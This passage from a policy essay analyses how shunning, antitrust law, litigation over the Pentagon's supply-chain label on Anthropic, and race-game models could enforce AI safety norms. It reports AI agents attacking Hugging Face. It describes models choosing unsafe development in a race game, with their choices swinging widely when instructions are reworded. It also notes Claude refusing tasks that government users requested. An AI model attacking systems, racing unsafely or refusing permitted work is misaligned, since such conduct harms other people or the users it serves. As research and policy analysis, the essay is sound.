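The case also shows how much secondary shunning can add to a threat. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, while its annual revenue was $14 billion, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), so losing that contract alone would have done little harm. But Anthropic told the court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the full restrictions stood.

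That estimate came from a company trying to win a lawsuit, and the California court temporarily blocked the full restrictions before they had time to work, on March 26, less than a month after Hegseth's announcement. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also kept selling Claude, even though all three do business with the Pentagon. Cloud providers brought in almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year. If the largest of them had obeyed Hegseth's order literally, Anthropic would have lost computing power as well as customers.

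### Two rulings on the designation

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled almost entirely in Anthropic's favor. She called Hegseth's order a secondary boycott, and the government conceded that no statute authorized it.

Lin also rejected the formal designation. The relevant law concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. She read it as covering hidden attacks, not open disagreement about a contract. Anthropic couldn't change or shut down Claude once the military had installed it, and the Pentagon tested each new version before using it.

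Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. In its risk memo, the Pentagon complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Its officials also kept negotiating after the designation, and one wrote that the two sides were very close to agreement. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

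On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The court applied a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply chain risk, which includes manipulating a product so that it denies its user a function. The majority held that the supplier's motives don't matter, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)).

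The majority accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch to disable Claude. But Anthropic shapes what each new version will do, and the military can't keep using old versions forever. The majority also disagreed with Lin about the government's motive, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI safety. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested.

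Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered only deliberate, deceptive subversion, and warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, also argues that the ruling treats open contract terms as sabotage. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position. He accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but argues that the military can't depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses.

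On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed similar pro-government decisions before.

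The Pentagon can currently keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but it can't order contractors to avoid Anthropic in the rest of their business.

Contractors had to drop a developer because it insisted on limits, some of which it defended on safety grounds. Boyd and Richerson's result that punishment can stabilize almost any norm applies here, since the same threat could have enforced stricter limits. If a rater wanted developers to be cautious and a government wanted them to comply, the two could give the same company opposite ratings, and contractors would probably follow whichever could hurt them more.

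The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also affect developers that follow a safety norm. Suppose a developer finds that its new model has reached a danger threshold, and withdraws or restricts it while the military is relying on it. If motives don't matter, the government might argue that this too is manipulation that denies a function. It is uncertain whether a court would agree, but the possibility gives developers a reason not to promise such measures.

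### When private companies may refuse together

Private companies have more freedom than the Pentagon to refuse business, as long as each decides alone. American antitrust law generally lets a company choose its customers, within limits such as discrimination law and the anti-boycott laws described earlier. A cloud provider could decide on its own to drop a developer with a poor safety rating. If several companies agree to drop the developer, they risk violating the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

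In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled against a system much like secondary shunning in AI. American dress designers were losing sales to cheap copies, so their guild refused to supply shops that sold the copies. It sent investigators into shops, circulated lists of those that didn't cooperate, and fined members for selling to a listed shop. The guild argued that it was protecting its members' designs from theft, but the Court held that this didn't justify the boycott. The Court also objected to the guild's use of private tribunals to judge and punish violations.

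A safety purpose doesn't necessarily make an agreement between competitors legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that an industry can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous could face the same objection. An agreement to test models before release would be easier to defend, since developers could still compete on price, quality and speed.

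Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), courts have usually weighed the benefits and harms of expelling a member from a cooperative before condemning the expulsion. They may condemn it automatically if the cooperative has market power or controls something that competitors need. If a few cloud companies with most of the world's computing power jointly shunned an AI developer, they could do it serious harm, but their market power would also make the agreement legally dangerous.

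The law gives more protection to consumers who boycott for political reasons. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court protected a boycott of white merchants by Black residents of a Mississippi county who demanded racial equality. The First Amendment would probably protect QuitGPT's peaceful appeals in the same way. But in 1990, the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their pay, because the lawyers stood to gain financially. A court might take a similar view if competitors boycotted an AI developer, even if they were sincerely worried about safety. Staff can resign, but federal labor law generally forbids a union to strike to make its employer stop dealing with another company.

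A recent dispute over advertising shows how legal risk can discourage shunning before a court rules. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media, part of a worldwide advertisers' association, set common standards to help advertisers avoid harmful content online. In August 2024, X sued the association and several advertisers, claiming they had organized an illegal boycott. The alliance closed within days, and the association said the accusations had drained its resources.

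In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, let the advertising company Omnicom buy a large competitor on condition that Omnicom not coordinate with others to withhold advertising from publishers for political reasons. Individual advertisers could still choose where to advertise.

The FTC also demanded documents from Media Matters, a nonprofit that had reported on advertisements appearing beside extremist posts on X. A federal judge blocked the demand in August 2025, finding that it was probably retaliation for protected speech. An AI safety rater would have similar protection for publishing honest opinions, but it would need enough money to defend itself. Companies that agreed to act together on its ratings would have weaker legal protection.

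A company considers these costs when it decides whether to shun a violator. In an earlier example, the threat to a provider's rating could offset a gain of up to 4.5 from serving the violator, so it would prevent a deal worth 2. Suppose the provider's refusal would cost the violator 20. Under American antitrust law, the violator could collect three times its loss, or 60, if it sued and won. If the provider sees a 5% chance of having to pay that, refusing has an expected legal cost of 3. Adding the lost deal brings the cost of refusing to 5, which is more than the 4.5 the threat can offset, so the provider keeps serving the violator.

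### What states and cities may do

States and cities can organize shunning by attaching conditions to their own purchases, but *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) limits this power. In 1996, Massachusetts generally barred its agencies from buying from companies that did business in Burma, which then had a military government. Three months later, Congress passed its own sanctions and gave the president discretion over how to use them. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the Massachusetts law because it interfered with the federal policy.

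Massachusetts pointed out that Congress had not overridden earlier state and city measures against South Africa. The Court answered that Congress's silence did not make such measures lawful. A state policy on AI would therefore be vulnerable if it conflicted with a federal one, though the Court did not rule that states can never consider a supplier's business relationships.

A state also can't always avoid this problem by claiming to act as an ordinary customer. Wisconsin once refused to buy from companies that had repeatedly violated federal labor law. In 1986, the Supreme Court ruled that the state was adding its own punishment to the penalties already in federal law. A state that refused to buy from cloud providers serving an AI violator might face the same objection if Congress passed a law on AI safety. A rule that the state's own AI systems must pass certain tests would be easier to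 defend, because it would concern what the state was buying.

### What a lawful safety standard would need

Companies can set safety standards together, and a product that fails them may lose sales. But competitors could use a standard to exclude a rival. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that an industry association had denied its gas burner a seal of approval after tests that competitors influenced, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead.

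In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against plastic pipes. They won the vote narrowly, but the Supreme Court let a verdict against them stand. A private standard is easier to defend if it rests on objective expert judgment and its procedures prevent companies with a financial interest from controlling the result.

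A lawful rater of AI developers should therefore be independent of them and their suppliers. It should publish precise criteria in advance, apply them equally to everyone, and let a developer see the evidence and appeal before giving it a bad rating. Lin faulted the Pentagon for punishing Anthropic without first giving it a chance to respond. The standard should demand no more than safety requires and should not regulate prices or output. A developer that fixes the problem should be able to regain its rating quickly. Many of these features would also make ratings more accurate.

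A 2004 law gives organizations that develop voluntary standards some extra protection in antitrust suits. Courts must weigh the benefits of an organization's standards work against the harms, and an organization that notifies the government of this work is liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. The protection does not extend to the companies that take part in developing the standards.

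The safest arrangement would be for the rater to publish its verdicts and for each company to decide alone how to respond. A bank could tell its cloud provider that it would leave if the provider kept serving violators, as long as the bank had not agreed on this with other banks. But each bank would then have to act without knowing whether others would too, which makes second-order free riding more tempting.

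Companies that wanted more certainty could ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a proposed agreement, although its answer would not prevent a private lawsuit. They could also lobby together for a law that required shunning or exempted it from antitrust rules, since the First Amendment and antitrust doctrine protect joint appeals to government. Such a law could remove much of the legal risk, but Congress or a regulator would then decide which developers companies could shun together.

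## Whether shunning can outweigh the gains of racing

Even lawful, accurate shunning would fail if a developer gained more by skipping safety work than it lost by being shunned. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) model this temptation as a game with specific numbers, which can be used to estimate how large the penalty would have to be.

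### A race between two companies

Two players each run a company. In every round, both choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each company also earns an income that depends on both choices:

| Company's choice | Income if the rival plays Safe | Income if the rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

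The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company further ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and companies that tie get 50 each.

Unsafe development pays more in every round, but a company that wins or ties after using it may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that played Unsafe in a third of its rounds has a 20% chance of losing everything. A company that loses the race always keeps its income.

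If both companies always play Safe, each can expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59. If only one always plays Unsafe, it can expect 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6 before accounting for the risk of a setback, while its safe rival gets 5.4. If both always play Unsafe, each gets 68 before accounting for that risk.

### How people and language models play it

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them at random, and 340 completed the game. The prize was worth £2. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers added the 10% group later, and it had a different mix of nationalities, so risk may not explain the whole difference.

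The researchers had predicted that people would play more carefully when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. A player who always chose Unsafe against a safe rival had an expected payoff of 48.6 at 60% and only 12.2 at 90%, but the higher risk made no measurable difference to how people played. Their willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict how they played either. These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to deter violations with larger penalties, although a company with money at stake would probably calculate more carefully than these participants. A loss in every round might also deter people more than a possible loss at the end.

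Participants responded more to each other. The odds that someone would choose Unsafe more than doubled after their opponent had done so. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker, because the effect of being behind depended on how Fernández Domingos and Han set up the analysis. Both results come from exploratory tests and don't establish causation. But if violations do provoke more violations, dealers would achieve most by shunning the first developer to break the norm.

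*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time. It chose Unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk was low and almost never when the risk was high, so it responded to the size of the penalty far more than people did.

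Instructions had an even larger effect. In the models Pham and colleagues tested this way, changing the personality described in the instructions from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A developer that let AI agents manage its research could therefore undo a penalty's effect by changing a few words in the agents' instructions. Some models may also be unable to weigh a penalty at all. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model the researchers tested separately, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

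### How much shunning would have to cost

The game doesn't include shunning, so this is a hypothetical example of what shunning would have to achieve. Suppose a developer always plays Unsafe against a rival that always plays Safe, and dealers shun it from the first round. If we ignore the risk of a setback, the developer gains 1.4 in each of nine rounds, or 12.6, plus the other half of the prize, worth 50, for a total gain of 62.6.

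Shunning must therefore lower the developer's payoff by about 7 a round. That is almost three times the violator's income of 2.4 and seven times what each of two safe companies earns. The comparison is the same as in the general stability condition, but the temptation here is very large.

Most of the temptation comes from the rule that companies share the prize if they tie. If tied companies each got the full 100, a company would gain only 12.6 by playing Unsafe, and a shunning penalty of 1.4 a round would be enough. If tied companies got nothing, the required penalty would rise to about 12.5. So shunning is much more likely to work in an industry with room for several successful developers than in one where the winner takes everything.

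The risk of a setback offsets part of the gain from racing. The next table assumes that the developer always plays Unsafe and bears the penalty of shunning even if it suffers a setback.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Cost per round needed against a safe rival | Cost per round needed against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| 60% | None | 2.4 |
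| 90% | None | 0.2 |

At 60% risk, a developer has no reason to play Unsafe throughout the race if its rival is safe, but it would still do so if its rival did. Moderate shunning could be enough to deter unsafe play here. However, the setback in the game hurts only the developer that took the risk. If an AI accident would mostly harm other people, the developer's own risk may be closer to the top of the table.

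The table also leaves out a less risky way to cheat, which is to play Unsafe for only one round. Against a rival that always plays Safe, this lets a developer finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize, a gain of 51.4 before the risk of a setback. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, one Unsafe round creates only a 10% chance of a setback, so the developer can expect about 99, which is 40 more than if it had played Safe.

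A penalty of 7 for each Unsafe round would be far too small to prevent this. Dealers would have to keep shunning the developer after it returned to safe development. If it cheated in the first round, a penalty of about 5.7 a round until the end would be enough to cancel the gain of 51.4. If it waited until the fifth round, the penalty would have to be about 10.3 a round, because on average only five rounds would be left, including that one.

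Late detection has a similar effect on a developer that plays Unsafe throughout. Suppose dealers find out after *k* rounds, where *k* is no more than 5, and a share *q* of them take part. If the damage is proportional to *q*, then leaving out the risk of a setback, shunning by all dealers would have to be capable of costing the developer at least

62.6 / (*q*(9 − *k*))

per round. With everyone taking part, a delay of three rounds raises the figure from 7 to about 10. If only half take part as well, it rises to about 21. Even this is optimistic, because the remaining dealers might take over much of the lost business.

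Dealers can't impose losses this large by taking away only the violator's current income, which is 2.4 a round, or 21.6 over the whole race. They would have to reduce the prize. A violator that kept its income would do worse than a safe developer only if its prize fell below 37.4. For that to happen, customers who make up almost two thirds of the final market would have to refuse to buy from it.

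### Slowing a violator down

Suppliers of computing power could instead make the violator lose the race. Suppose a developer's speed is proportional to its computing power, the race lasts exactly nine rounds, and the developer can't replace what it loses. If suppliers take away a third of an Unsafe developer's computing power at the start, it moves 1 step a round and ties with its safe rival. If they take away slightly more, it loses the prize and ends up with 21.6 instead of the 59 it could have earned by playing Safe.

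| Rounds before suppliers act | Computing power the violator must lose to fall behind |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than a third |
| 3 | More than half |
| 5 | More than three quarters |
| 6 | Even losing all of it produces only a tie |

A few suppliers could therefore have the same effect as most of the world's customers, but only if they acted early. Cutting off a developer's computing power after it has released a model may no longer change who wins the race, which is a strong reason to detect violations while the model is still in training.

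### When rivals slow down by themselves

Shunning would be less necessary if developers had their own reasons to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is below 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of this knowledge, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, whereas a reckless company in the experimental race game endangered only itself.

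A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. If both pace themselves, meaning that they advance only as fast as safety knowledge, profits grow at *g*(α − β) and there is no risk. Suppose the rate of disaster is a constant λ whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge, and firms discount future profits at a rate *r*. For each unit of current profit, the future is then worth

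1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)) if both pace, and 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ) if both race.

Pacing is worth more than racing when the risk λ exceeds (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra growth that both firms get by racing. If the risk is lower, pacing can't last, because either firm can secure the value of racing whatever its rival does.

A second threshold lies at (1 − *g*)α, the extra growth a firm gets from its own racing. Above it, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by pausing its advance for a while even if its rival never slowed down. Between the two thresholds, firms might race or pace, depending on what they expect of each other.

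For example, suppose safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed, α is 20% a year and β is 10%. Pacing is possible only if the risk of disaster is at least 5% a year, and racing remains possible until the risk exceeds 10%. If AI made profits grow five times as fast, both thresholds would be five times as high. Firms in this model count a disaster only as lost profit, so they would accept risks that would appall the public.

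Two firms can sustain pacing by both agreeing to race forever if either departs from the plan. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is below the second threshold, this threat works if and only if each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing. The threat is more credible than secondary shunning, because a firm whose rival has started racing does best to race too, whereas a cloud provider loses money by dropping a violator.

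Pacing is harder when one firm is ahead. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the follower races, and the leader eventually slows down and lets it catch up. If safety knowledge is too far behind, the leader would rather keep its lead and accept the risk.

Firms also need to learn quickly what their rivals are doing. A developer that trains a secret model can build a lead before anyone responds. In the example above, with a risk of 6% a year and a discount rate of 15%, pacing survives only if firms discover each other's progress within about two years. With a risk of 5.5%, they have about one year. If all the rates were five times as high, as they might be in AI, the two-year limit would shrink to about five months.

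Shunning could make pacing easier to sustain. Suppose dealers shunned any firm that raced, and this reduced the growth of profits under joint racing from 10% to 8% a year. Pacing would then become worthwhile at a disaster risk of 3% a year instead of 5%. This is a rough extension of the model, but it suggests that shunning doesn't have to cancel the whole gain from racing if developers also fear a disaster. Shunning would have little effect on a developer that considered the risk negligible.

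### The proposal to pace the frontier

Anthropic's behavior in 2026 fits this account fairly well. When it weakened its pause pledge in February, it argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry slow down together. His reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The plan has three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments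 would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. According to Amodei, some forms of coordination in the second would need government support for legal reasons.

Evaluators inside a company can shorten the time in which it could race in secret, though they can't slow it down by themselves. Fudenberg and Koh make the same point about their model. The evaluators would have to tell rivals enough to show whether the company was racing, without revealing how its models worked.

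The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX soon endorsed the idea, and *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) described it as gaining support. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed that the race was dangerous but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

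Anthropic's lead also matters in the model. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not require developers to sacrifice commercial advantage, but in Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium, the leader gives up its lead. A competitor that had to slow down while still behind would have less reason to agree to pacing and more reason to cheat.

On September 29, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an invitation for the companies to press ahead and police themselves. The accord gives raters some promises to check, but voluntary promises don't change the payoffs of a race unless someone penalizes companies for breaking them. The government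 was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace frontier AI development more generally.

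The same essay describes a kind of shunning that Amodei thinks already works. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The account comes from an executive whose company benefits from it, and copying a practice that recruits like is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the lead in a race. Still, it suggests that primary shunning by staff can influence developers even without a formal rating.

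### Suppliers who could decide the race

Besides Nvidia and the large cloud providers, ASML and TSMC are also chokepoints in the supply of computing power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most leading AI chips. In the example of a violator that loses speed, a single provider of more than a third of its computing power could make it lose the race by cutting it off immediately, if nobody replaced that provider.

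But a developer that expects to gain 62.6 by racing can share some of that with providers that would otherwise refuse to deal with it. In the earlier example of the refusal condition, the threat to a provider's rating could offset a deal worth up to 4.5. If both examples used the same units, the developer could pay 4.6 each to as many as 13 such providers and still come out ahead. A developer that depends on fewer providers can offer each of them more, so concentration makes bribes easier to afford as well as making a refusal more powerful.

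Some suppliers would profit without a bribe because they own shares in developers. A supplier that owns 10% of the violator would gain about 6.3 from the violation, which is more than 4.5.

A supplier that also owned 10% of the safe rival would lose most of this gain. The two developers together earn 118 if both are safe and 127 if one races, so the supplier's shares would earn only 0.9 more. With a maximum setback risk of 10%, the expected total when one races falls to about 115, and the supplier would prefer both developers to be safe. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has less reason to help one beat the other by neglecting safety.

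But suppliers earn money by selling computing power, and racing developers buy more of it. A chip company might be willing to drop one reckless customer whose place others would take, but it would have much less reason to support a norm that slowed the whole industry. Nvidia took part in the White House meeting on the accord, according to Open Magazine, so the government could ask it to help enforce the companies' promises.

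### Certification backed by trade limits

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed giving this power to states in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new International AI Organization would certify countries whose regulation of AI met international standards. It would not certify individual companies. Other countries could ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries and ban exports of specialized chips to them. They could also require countries to adopt both bans in order to be certified.

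That last condition is secondary shunning between states. A country that kept selling chips to an uncertified country could lose its certificate, even if it regulated its own developers perfectly. Trager and colleagues borrowed partly from the Financial Action Task Force, whose grey list also judges countries by how well they regulate.

Trade limits could impose a penalty as large as the race game requires. Import bans reduce the prize by closing markets, and export bans slow the racers they target. Companies would only have to consult one list of countries. They would not have to agree among themselves whom to avoid, which removes much of the antitrust problem.

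Certifying countries instead of developers would make punishment less precise. A careful developer in an uncertified country would suffer for its government's failures, while a reckless one in a certified country might escape punishment until its regulator acted. Certification would also be hardest to withdraw from the United States, which is home to most of the leading developers and, like the largest Chinese banks, may be too important to punish.

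The threat of shunning also works only if a country has something to lose. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. If China expects to be denied advanced chips however well it regulates its developers, the threat to withhold them gives it no extra reason to comply. A certificate that brought access to more chips would give it a reason, but those chips could help Chinese developers race if the agreement collapsed.

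Other proposals rely on force instead of trade. Fudenberg and Koh cite work by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) and by the AI Futures Project (2026) on how the United States and China might sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centers. An attack could stop a violator almost immediately, even if every supplier kept selling to it, but it could also start a war.
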